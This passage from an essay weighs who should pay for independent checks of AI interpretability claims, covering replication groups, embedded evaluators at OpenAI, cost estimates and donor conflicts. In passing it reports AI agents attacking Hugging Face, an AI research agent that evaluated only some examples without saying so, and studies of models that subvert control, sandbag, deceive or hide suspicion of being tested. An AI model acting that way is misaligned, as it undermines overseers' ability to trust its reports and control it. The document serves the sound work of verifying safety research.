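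Roe doubted that companies check these claims internally, though he admitted that outsiders can't know. If they do, he said, the results stay private and nobody else benefits. He thought it risky to wait for a company to notice that a technique doesn't work, when a replication team could find the problem much earlier. Internal checks also use up the time of careful safety researchers who could be building something better.

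AI companies do correct their methods, sometimes in public. Google DeepMind published its own negative results on sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic adopted an improvement to its Jacobian lens from outside the company. But Anthropic told METR privately about the flaws in one of its experiments on covert behaviour, and an outsider who had read only the company's own report would not have known about them.

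Companies also pay outsiders to do research. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have gone through its fellowship programme since early 2025, and that over 65 per cent of them have published work from it. That work includes circuit-tracer and Shone and Dunlap's studies of neurons. The fellows have Anthropic mentors and work on questions that Anthropic ranks among its highest priorities, so a fellow who wanted to refute a well-known Anthropic result would first have to persuade Anthropic that this was a priority.

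OpenAI (2026) has announced a similar fellowship for external researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027, with priorities that include safety evaluation and robustness. Schemes like these probably help verification more by training people than by paying for checks, since some of the fellows will later be able to check company claims with funding from other sources.

### Rivals and startups

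A rival company has a selfish reason to check a new method, since it must decide whether to copy it. For example, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped test both the Jacobian lens and Anthropic's claim about autoencoder classifiers. Rivals have expert staff and plenty of chips, so they are probably the best at checking methods.

Rival companies are much less useful for checking claims about a particular closed model. Nanda could test the Jacobian lens on Qwen, but he could not test whether Claude plans its rhymes. A rival can also stop once it has learned enough to make its own decision. Nanda's team judged the lens worth using and left open why its poetry and arithmetic experiments had failed. That was a sensible place for Google DeepMind to stop, but anyone asking whether language models in general plan ahead would have needed the answer.

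Startups have a different problem. Goodfire's business depends on interpretability working, so it has good reason to expose the weaknesses of a competing method, and its research on neurons did undercut the case for sparse autoencoders. It has much less reason to show that the whole approach fails. Its customers, investors and possible buyers are also the companies whose claims need checking. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, The Information reported, before naming it one of its four outside assessors. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers discount an assessor's conclusions, but it doesn't change the assessor's incentives.

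### Universities, governments and people at home

Heap and colleagues and Ronge and colleagues all work at universities, where replication should be rare if science funders give it a zero for novelty. Their papers were publishable because both found something surprising. Heap and colleagues found that an automatic score didn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, and Ronge and colleagues found a coffee feature that fires on coffins. If every feature had matched its label, the second paper would have been much duller and harder to publish.

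Universities are therefore likely to publish refutations more readily than confirmations, so someone who reads only the published checks may become too pessimistic. Roe expects most replications to find that everything works apart from at most two very minor problems. He thinks those results are worth publishing too, because researchers otherwise can't know which papers they can safely build on. He says that senior safety researchers, including Anthropic employees, have told him privately that they worry about work not replicating.

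Outside checks can also be slow. Heap and colleagues published 15 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Ronge and colleagues 20 months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which stress-tests the claim that models plan their rhymes, appeared 18 months after Anthropic's poetry experiments. On one small Qwen model, the steering effect was a factor of 3.5 or 33,860, depending on which feature was injected, and papers that rely on one hand-picked feature don't report how much their results could vary with that choice.

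Anthropic's team now wants its work to affect safety within 18 months, so a check that takes 15 to 20 months may finish after the company has acted on the claim. A donor might therefore get more from paying for a faster check than for one that would not otherwise happen.

Governments are a promising source of independent checks because taxpayers fund them and they have no method to sell. The UK AI Security Institute ran the auditing game for sandbagging and the steering test that used the bookshelf direction as a control, which a company under pressure to publish can easily leave out. Most of the institute's funding for outside research seems to have other purposes, though. It funds 60 alignment projects. In one of them, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are developing new theory, not checking published results, and use the study of rules, incentives and information to design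 ways of controlling advanced AI.

Unpaid researchers online check these claims fastest. The inneratom-ai group responded to Goodfire's paper on neurons within two weeks, and several people rebuilt the Jacobian lens soon after Anthropic described it. Coding agents are making this work easier. But the quality varies, and the failed introspection test on Llama 3.1 405B missed the layers where the effect was strongest. Unpaid researchers also work on whatever interests them. Roe considered offering them bounties instead of hiring staff, but concluded that this wouldn't work for ambitious replications, because even a minimal one can cost thousands of dollars in computing alone.

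Another reader asked Roe why important results don't attract scrutiny by themselves. METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete, for instance, drew many critics once people started relying on it. Roe answered that by the time a result draws that scrutiny, other research already rests on it. A third reader asked for an example of an important safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. Roe named *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training*, by the non-profit Redwood Research, and noted that its authors had since admitted that parts of the original write-up were misleading. One case in which researchers corrected themselves is weak evidence that the field needs a paid replication team. Roe replied that most problems are subtler than a false paper and hard to explain in a comment.

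### Assessors inside the companies

Almost all these suppliers work on open models. Checks on closed models will most likely come from outside evaluators working inside companies, which is a new arrangement. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

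OpenAI's pilot began to take shape in November. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will see raw written reasoning, internal evaluations, many training transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe.

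In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

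Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, and also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right. That the pilot was voluntary is also a weakness, because OpenAI could decline to repeat it.

The pilot has little to do with most of the interpretability claims at issue. Apollo Research and Transluce describe work on how models behave, what they write in their reasoning, and whether OpenAI's tests would catch misconduct. That work bears on whether an audit would find a hidden problem. Transluce may run some of its own tools on the models, but the materials it lists do not include activations, so it has no obvious way to check whether a feature inside GPT-6 Astra means what OpenAI's researchers think it means. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information from published results, and Transluce has agreed not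 to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

Who pays for the pilot matters to the fourth premise. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. The salaries must come from elsewhere, and since Transluce is a non-profit, probably largely from donors. At least some of what looks like an alternative to philanthropy therefore depends on it.

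### Who paid for the checks so far

Checks on open models have depended on grants in a similar way. In September 2023, a month before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, published their own version of the technique in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The paper was in effect an unplanned replication. Its acknowledgements list two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. They also mention MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and was funded at the time by a charity called AI Safety Support.

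| Check | Where the checkers worked | Support |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | With EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy, Long Term Future Fund and MATS; computing from CoreWeave; model credits from OpenAI |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | MIT; Google DeepMind (senior author) | Google DeepMind, as the senior author's employer |
| Heap and colleagues | University of Bristol | No grant named in the main text; free software from EleutherAI |
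| Ronge and colleagues | Munich School of Philosophy; Caltech | No grant named in the main text; free autoencoders and the Neuronpedia website |
| Nanda's replication of the Jacobian lens on Qwen | Google DeepMind; two MATS scholars | Google DeepMind, as Nanda's employer; MATS |
| The introspection test on Llama 3.1 405B | Independent | Rented chips |

None of this support appears to have been meant for checking a company's claim. Universities and companies paid people to do research in general, and some of those people chose to test what Anthropic had published, which is evidence against the fourth premise.

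But the table also shows that the cheap checks depended on earlier spending. Heap and colleagues built on EleutherAI's software for training autoencoders and labelling features, and Ronge and colleagues used ready-made features for Llama. If nobody had paid for those tools, a philosopher in Munich could hardly have tested a claim about sparse autoencoders. These checks happened without further grants, but not entirely without philanthropy. A donor could reasonably conclude that paying for free tools and ready-made features for open models is better than paying for individual checks, since each one makes many later checks cheap.

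### What donors have offered

Roe's original 2025 post on LessWrong drew offers of money as well as criticism. One reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 in the first year to an organisation that replicated important safety papers, but stressed that this was not a promise. Someone who helps to run the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds, was confident that such a group would easily raise money there and said they would personally allocate at least $50,000. A third person offered $500 for a single replication. However, one commenter who had considered the same idea set up a for-profit company instead, because they expected donors to provide too little.

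Roe's plan seems to have become Second Look Research, which ran a summer fellowship in 2026 to replicate AI safety papers. The group found, for example, that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5. It now proposes to rerun selected experiments whenever a major model comes out, starting with one part-time undergraduate on staff. Only a small part of its work covers interpretability. One replication tests whether open models can control their own internal states, but most of the experiments on its list concern behaviour or written reasoning, with little on features or circuits.

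The Echo Prize is a smaller scheme that pays people to replicate foundational safety results, starting with students because they cost less. Max Niederman runs it and provides most of the money, and he is looking for judges and more donors. One or two enthusiastic people can start this kind of work, but it is risky to depend on them for checks that need to appear within months of every important claim.

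The large funders could pay for far more than the $200,000 a year that Roe first suggested for a replication team. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, judging by its public records, and may give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and could direct $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million for AI resilience, a programme that includes model safety, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would gain from a favourable answer if it funded tests of OpenAI's claims.

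None of these funders seems to have set money aside for verifying interpretability claims, and their grants go mostly to new research. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years, to develop new methods for detecting and reducing deception in AI models. An applicant who wanted to test whether existing methods work would have had to present the tests as part of developing a new one, a problem similar to the one Brodeur had with novelty scores. The AI Safety Fund, to which AI developers and philanthropists have given over $10 million, has paid for projects such as tests of AI agents' skill at cyberattacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

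A verification group could have qualified for funding under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The funder planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on a list of technical research areas, and was willing to pay for anything from credits for using commercial models to starting new organisations. Open Philanthropy also funds replication in economics, so it already accepts the principle of paying to check research.

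So a lack of money is probably not the problem. Funders may think verification is less useful than new research, or may have received few good proposals for it. Second Look Research's staff say that reruns of old experiments rarely lead to a full publication, so the strongest researchers prefer other work. They say the only real bottleneck is competent analysis of the results. If so, a grant would help mainly by creating a respectable job that neither universities nor companies offer.

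### A rough calculation

The value of a check depends on three probabilities: that the claim contains a material error, that the check would detect it, and that nobody else would have checked. Multiplying them gives the chance that the check exposes an error that would otherwise have gone undetected. All numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Claim being checked | Material error | Check detects it | Nobody else checks | Value |
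|---|---|---|---|---|
| About an open model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| About a closed model, without access | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| About a closed model, with access | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 |

If a funder paid for 1,000 checks of each kind, the checks on open models would expose about 24 errors that nobody else would have found. Checks on closed models would expose about 54 without access to the model and about 216 with it. A check on an open model is four times as likely to detect an error as a check on a closed model without access, but it exposes less than half as many of these errors because somebody else would probably have done the same work. Grants may therefore make the least difference to the easiest checks.

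A 0.1 chance that nobody else checks suits a famous claim, such as the one about the Jacobian lens, which at least half a dozen people and teams tested within months. An ordinary claim about an open model may attract nobody. If the chance that nobody else checks it is 0.6, the value of a check rises to 0.144, well above the value for a closed model without access. The two values are equal when that chance is 0.225. A funder choosing between claims should therefore consider how much attention each one is getting, as well as whether the model is open. A neglected claim may be one that nobody relies on, in which case an error in it does little harm.

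Timing changes the result just as much. If other people would eventually check nine out of ten claims about open models, but half of those checks would come too late to affect a decision, the chance that nobody else checks in time is 0.1 + 0.45, or 0.55, and the value of a prompt check is 0.132. On those numbers, a team that reliably finished within a few weeks would be worth more than five times as much as one that duplicated other people's checks at the same pace.

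Access to a closed model adds 0.162 to the value of a check, three times the 0.054 it is worth without access. But a grant can't buy access, because the company decides who gets it. If the funder's team has a one-in-four chance of getting in, the expected value is 0.054 plus a quarter of 0.162, or about 0.095. That is still about four times the value of checking a famous claim about an open model. The estimate assumes that the team can publish what it finds. If the company required certain results to stay private, the check would be worth less to the public, though the company's staff could still correct any error the team found.

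If a company has capable assessors inside, the chance that nobody else would check also falls. If that chance is 0.5, the value of a check with access is 0.12. For a claim about a feature, assessors who never look at activations would barely lower the chance, so a funder would need to know what the assessors examine. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders can't test a company's safety properly without the same access as an employee. If that is right, the 0.2 for detection without access may be too high for many claims about closed models.

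The chance of a material error is the same in every row, so changing it scales all the values equally and doesn't affect their order. Roe expects most papers to turn out to be fine, which suggests a figure below 0.3. The calculation also ignores cost. A check with access to a closed model is worth nine times as much as a check of a famous claim about an open one, so it is worth more per dollar only if it costs less than nine times as much.

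A replication team that measured itself by the number of papers it checked would drift towards open models, where the code is public and the work is quick. Roe plans to choose papers by how much they influence the way people talk about AI safety, how much other research depends on them, how likely they are to fail, how hard they are to replicate and how recent they are. The reader who raised internal replication pointed out that these criteria omit whether somebody else has already done the work or has a strong reason to do it.

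## What a verification body would cost, change and risk

The Institute for Replication is a working model for a body that would check interpretability claims. Abel Brodeur founded it in 2021, but the idea goes back to his time as a master's student in Paris, when he studied whether smoking bans in the United States reduced smoking. He told Klemin that he ran 1,000 regressions, found nothing in 950 of them, and kept "torturing the data" until he could show a drop of three or four percentage points. In the end he handed in a thesis that reported no significant effect, though many well-known papers on the question, often using the same data, found dramatic ones.

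### How the Institute for Replication works

The institute picks papers from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code, and first checks that outsiders can get the files. Its editors may then invite someone who knows the literature to test the paper. Otherwise, a team picks it for a Replication Game, a one-day event where teams of three to five researchers from the same subfield each test a published result. Teams choose from a shortlist of about five papers, which they get three weeks ahead. About 700 people took part in 2023.

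*Institute for Replication* (Brodeur, 2024) lists the institute's rules for replications. Replicators write down their analysis plan in advance. They can't be colleagues, friends or recent collaborators of the original authors, they may stay anonymous, and they gain nothing by finding a mistake. The chair reviews each report and sends it to the original authors, and the institute then releases the report and any reply together. Brodeur got answers from 95 per cent of the authors he wrote to. Replicators and authors still disagreed at the end in 18 per cent of the articles.

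Brodeur and his staff often have to mediate those disagreements between authors and replicators. The mediation can take months, and he calls it "incredibly complicated". In its early days the institute paid replicators $5,000 per study. In 2024 Brodeur planned to pay the same sum for lab experiments and for studies whose data replicators can access only in a secure data centre.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (*Nature*, 2026) covers the first 110 papers. Teams reproduced the published results 85 per cent of the time. When they analysed the same data in other reasonable ways, 72 per cent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found lower rates, so 72 per cent may be too high.

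A closer look at 17 papers from the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious economics journals, had worse results. *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, by Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, first reported that an average of 46 per cent of its robustness tests were significant. Two independent experts then reviewed each report. The average rose to 51 per cent, with a range from 0 to 93, when the study counted only the tests that the experts rated at least as valid as the original analysis, according to the revised abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025). Unfair tests therefore explain little of the problem. The economists surveyed for the study were too optimistic overall but could predict which papers would hold up best.

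Supporters also hope the institute will deter careless work. Jordan Dworkin, who recommended Open Philanthropy's most recent grant to it, argues that an author who expects a 50 per cent chance of being checked has much less reason to run ten analyses and publish the best one. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The newer papers in the 17 were no more robust than those from 2013, although most of the work on the newer papers was probably done before the institute existed.

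*Is economics self-correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2024) examined critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. Other economists barely cited the comments and went on citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found a substantive problem. Data editors, who check an accepted paper's files before publication, seem to have had more effect. In the journals the institute draws on, the share of papers with shared files rose from 59 per cent in 2014 to almost 90 per cent in 2021–2023, and journals that appointed a data editor saw much of their improvement within a year. Economists apparently respond much more to someone who can hold up their paper than to someone who criticises it after publication.

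### Cancer biology, and where the comparison with AI breaks

A larger and more expensive precedent comes from cancer research. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt, funded by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team completed 50. None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors, who gave no help at all for 32 per cent of them. A replication took 197 weeks on average, and each completed experiment cost about $53,000.

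The Center for Open Science's *Project Overview* reports that 46 per cent of 158 effects passed more of the tests for a successful replication than they failed. The effects found in the replications were on average 85 per cent smaller than the original ones.

Interpretability research doesn't involve animal experiments, so checks should be cheaper and faster. But it lacks several things that replication projects in other fields relied on. The Institute for Replication first checks whether a study's data and code are public, and nearly every claim about the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini would fail that test. The closest equivalent in economics is a study that uses restricted data, which a replicator has to visit a data centre to access, but in AI the company that owns the data centre also wrote the paper.

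Models also go out of date quickly. A check that took 197 weeks, or nearly four years, would describe a model that nobody uses anymore. Claims about a method last longer than claims about one model, so a verifier would probably check methods thoroughly and individual models quickly.

Finally, few people write interpretability papers, and few can check them. The institute can usually find an economist who has never met the authors, but in interpretability a ban on friends and recent collaborators would rule out many of the best reviewers. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic chose to review the Jacobian lens, used to work on Anthropic's interpretability team. The field's small size could make deterrence work better, though, because a modest team could check half of the important interpretability claims that three or four companies make in a year, while no institute can check half of economics.

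### How a standing verifier would work

Such a team might check, for example, Anthropic's claim, based on natural language autoencoders, that Claude often suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this.

To choose which claims to check, the verifier's staff would list the interpretability findings in the companies' system cards and risk reports, and ask what each company would do differently if a finding were false. The claim about unwritten suspicion would rank high because it affects how far a company can trust its safety tests. The staff could also quickly survey researchers for guesses about which claims are fragile, since economists turned out to be good at such guesses.

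Checking only suspicious claims would be a mistake. Roe's *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, because a team sent to find them will come back with convincing stories whether or not there are any ghosts. Checking a few claims picked at random would show how often ordinary ones hold up.

Next, the verifier would ask the company for its draft and code before publication, on terms that let the company comment on the verifier's findings but not veto them. If the company refused, the verifier would say so publicly and test whatever it could on open models.

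Then the two sides would agree on a test. The verifier could take one of the open-weight models for which Anthropic has released an autoencoder and train it on documents which say that a certain file name appears only in safety tests. It would ask the model about the file name to check that it had learned this, then give it ordinary tasks, half of them containing the file name, and count how often the autoencoder's descriptions mention a test. Because the verifier planted the belief, it would know when the descriptions should mention one. The two sides might agree beforehand that the method passes if the descriptions mention a test in at least half of the tasks with the file name and at most 5 per cent of the others. If it passed, the company could run the same procedure on a copy of Claude.

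The cancer project is a good argument for settling all this in advance. For one replication on a rare bone cancer, the team could not get all of the original cell lines, and the reviewers who approved the plan did not object to using similar ones. When the replication did not find the original effect, reviewers raised the cell lines as a possible reason and asked the team to call the replication inconclusive, but the team declined.

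If an experiment failed, the verifier would ask the original researchers for help. Roe plans to implement a paper from scratch, exactly as written, before contacting them. Sometimes the condition the paper left out is a finding in itself, for instance that an effect appears only with one setting on small models. If nobody can find the cause of the failure, Roe would publish what the team tried and say that the implications are unclear.

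The verifier would publish both successes and failures, along with the company's reply, which the company would have a few weeks to write. Six months later, someone would check whether the company had corrected its paper and whether the next system card repeated the claim. Given what happened to the comments in the *American Economic Review*, this follow-up is worth paying someone to do.

### What a check costs

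The cost of checking research has varied widely. Open Philanthropy gave the Leibniz Institute for Economic Research about $80,000 to replicate 30 papers in development economics, or roughly $2,700 each, while checking a cancer experiment cost $53,000. There are no standard prices for checking interpretability claims, so the figures below rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

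Suppose a capable researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads, or about $1,100 per working day. Teams at the Institute for Replication worked an average of 13 days on each paper, though this varied enormously. At that pace, a check on an open model would cost about $14,000 in staff time. Computing might add $3,000. For the test with the file name, the main stage of training a new autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B would take 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 an hour.

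Checking a claim about a closed model requires negotiating with the company, following security rules and working with unfamiliar internal tools. Sixty days of work would cost about $65,000 if the company supplied the chips. On the same assumptions, Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, would cost about $500,000, although it covers much more than one claim.

| Item | Number per year | Cost |
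|---|---|---|
| Checks on open models, at $17,000 | 30 | $510,000 |
| Checks on closed models, at $65,000 | 6 | $390,000 |
| A director, and an editor for disputes and follow-up | 2 | $500,000 |
| Total | | $1,400,000 |

Good Ventures' *University of Ottawa — Institute for Replication* (2024) records a grant of just over $1 million for two years of the institute's work. The verifier would cost almost three times as much per year, mostly because AI researchers are expensive. At these prices, a closed-model check costs about four times as much as an open-model one. On the earlier arithmetic, it would remain the better buy until it cost nine times as much, provided the company grants access.

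Coding agents can reduce the cost of a check. Anthropic reported that its automated agents did 800 hours of research on small open models for about $18,000, or $22 an hour including the training runs. If 100 hours of agent work reduced the human work on an open-model check from 13 days to 4, the cost would fall from $17,000 to about $10,000.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent to check interpretability research. It reads the report, runs the code, has a second agent repeat the experiments without seeing the report, and tests the finding on new models or data. They gave it 30 pieces of research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human judges spent 2.2 hours on each and found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and raised 51 problems that the judges had missed. When the agent could not run code, its agreement with the judges fell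 from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent.

More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many of those failures were missing packages or errors in loading a model, so this figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the conclusions were false. Other failures were more serious, such as one in a study of how a model predicts acronyms. The agent got a correlation of 0.72 where the report gave 0.66, because the original researcher, itself an AI agent, had evaluated only some of the examples without saying so. The three judges also co-wrote the paper, and only one judge assessed each project, so the comparison is small and not independent.

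People still have to do the harder part. The agent missed 20 of the 87 failures that people found. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial with economists and other social scientists. AI working largely alone reproduced 37 per cent of results, while teams with AI help did no better than teams without it and seemed to spot fewer major errors. Agents have improved a great deal since that trial, but the teams may have missed errors because people paid less attention, as much as because the AI was less able. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes newer runs in which agents matched all 158 of the targets they had drawn from four papers, though repeated runs disagreed about what the targets were.

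People should therefore decide what a claim implies and which result would refute it. This matters especially for famous findings, because an agent trained on the paper can repeat its conclusion without testing it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) argues from six earlier circuit studies that an agent's agreement with the published explanation can hide deeper problems. Bai and colleagues' agent runs on Claude Code, which is Anthropic's product, so a verifier who uses it to check Anthropic's papers should also run a competitor's agent.

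### Who would act on a bad result

Outsiders have prompted companies to change a method or a document. Anthropic built an outside improvement into its Jacobian lens, and it revised a risk report after METR's review. There appears to be no documented case of a company delaying a release, dropping a monitor or retraining a model after an outsider refuted an interpretability claim. Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders comes closest, but its own team had produced the negative results. Companies rarely explain why they abandon a tool, so there may be cases that nobody outside knows about, but a donor can't count on verification having this effect.

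Evaluators are more likely to use a verifier's findings. If a verifier had shown that natural language autoencoders miss most planted beliefs, METR could cite that in its next review of a risk report as a reason to discount a reassuring reading from one, without needing any new access. An evaluator would also probably read the result of a check it had paid for, and could commission one as Open Philanthropy did when it hired the Institute for Replication before deciding on grants.

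A failed check matters to a regulator only if the company has used the finding to support a claim it made to the regulator. Interpretability is usually one of several kinds of evidence in such documents, so a company could drop it and keep the conclusion. Other researchers can respond immediately by not building on the result, but the record in economics is discouraging here too. Ankel-Peters and colleagues found that original authors and replicators often disagreed about whether the original contribution held up, which gives other researchers an excuse to keep building on it.

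The success of data editors suggests a different approach. A company could promise not to use any interpretability finding in a safety argument until an outsider has tested it, or METR could announce that it will give no weight to untested findings. Donors can't impose either rule, but they can refuse to fund research whose code and data stay private, and that condition would cover a good part of the academic field.

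### Objections to the verifier

A verifier that needs access to closed models depends on the goodwill of the companies it criticises. Publishing refusals of access helps a little, and work on open models lets the team continue when a company shuts it out. It would help more if several companies signed the same terms, because one that withdrew would then stand out, but any of them could still leave.

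The same dependence affects staff. Roe notes that Goodfire drew criticism over non-disparagement agreements its employees had signed, and that Anthropic had faced a similar controversy. Former employees are among the people best able to check these claims, but some may not be free to publish unfavorable findings. A verifier would have to ask every recruit about such agreements before assigning any work.

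The donors also have conflicts of interest. The most obvious is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar conflict because Jaan Tallinn, who funds it, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

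A donor could commit several years of funding at the start, let the verifier choose which claims to check, and disclose its own investments, but the verifier would still want its grant renewed. Spending each donor's money only on checks of companies in which the donor has no stake would replace a motive to be lenient with a motive to be harsh.

A more basic objection is that interpretability may not matter much. In *AuditBench*, a large test with planted flaws, the best tools for finding the flaws needed no access to activations. If companies would make the same decisions without interpretability, even a perfect check of its claims is worth nothing. The verifier's first step, reading a year of system cards, is supposed to catch this. If its staff find no decision that rests on an interpretability claim, the verifier should move to other kinds of safety claim or close. Showing that a popular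 method doesn't work still has some value, because it frees researchers for other work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research has far more promising directions than human researchers to pursue them.

That shortage is also an argument against the verifier, which would employ four or five of those researchers. They could instead teach, take up a neglected research agenda, or join an auditor such as METR or Apollo Research, which examines a whole model and can already get access to companies. Joining an auditor looks like the strongest alternative, since a team there could check interpretability claims with the access and reputation that a new body would need years to earn. But an auditor has more to lose by annoying a company, so it may be slower to publish a refutation.

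Teaching competes with verification less than it seems to. The Institute for Replication's games train young economists while they check papers, and students could do the same with interpretability papers, using the many open models available. A few game days a year would cost little, and a donor could see from them whether enough good people want this work before anyone founds an organisation.

Coefficient Giving would have another reason to hesitate. While recruiting in May 2026, it said its AI funding was short of grantmakers, not money. It expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year. One critic objected that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research. The funder's side replied that some such groups fall below its bar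 for additional funding and others are waiting for staff to review them.

If the funder is right, the scarce resource is the grantmaker's time. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year directs about $130,000 per working day. A $1.4 million grant to a verifier would therefore have to take less than 11 working days of the grantmaker's time, or do more good per dollar than the grants it displaces. Finding a founder and designing a new organisation would take much longer. Coefficient Giving says it now prefers this kind of work, and its list of missing projects includes more specialised third-party auditors, so it might be willing to spend the time. A smaller donor with time to spare could do this work instead, and a grant that adds a verification team to an existing organisation would take much less time.
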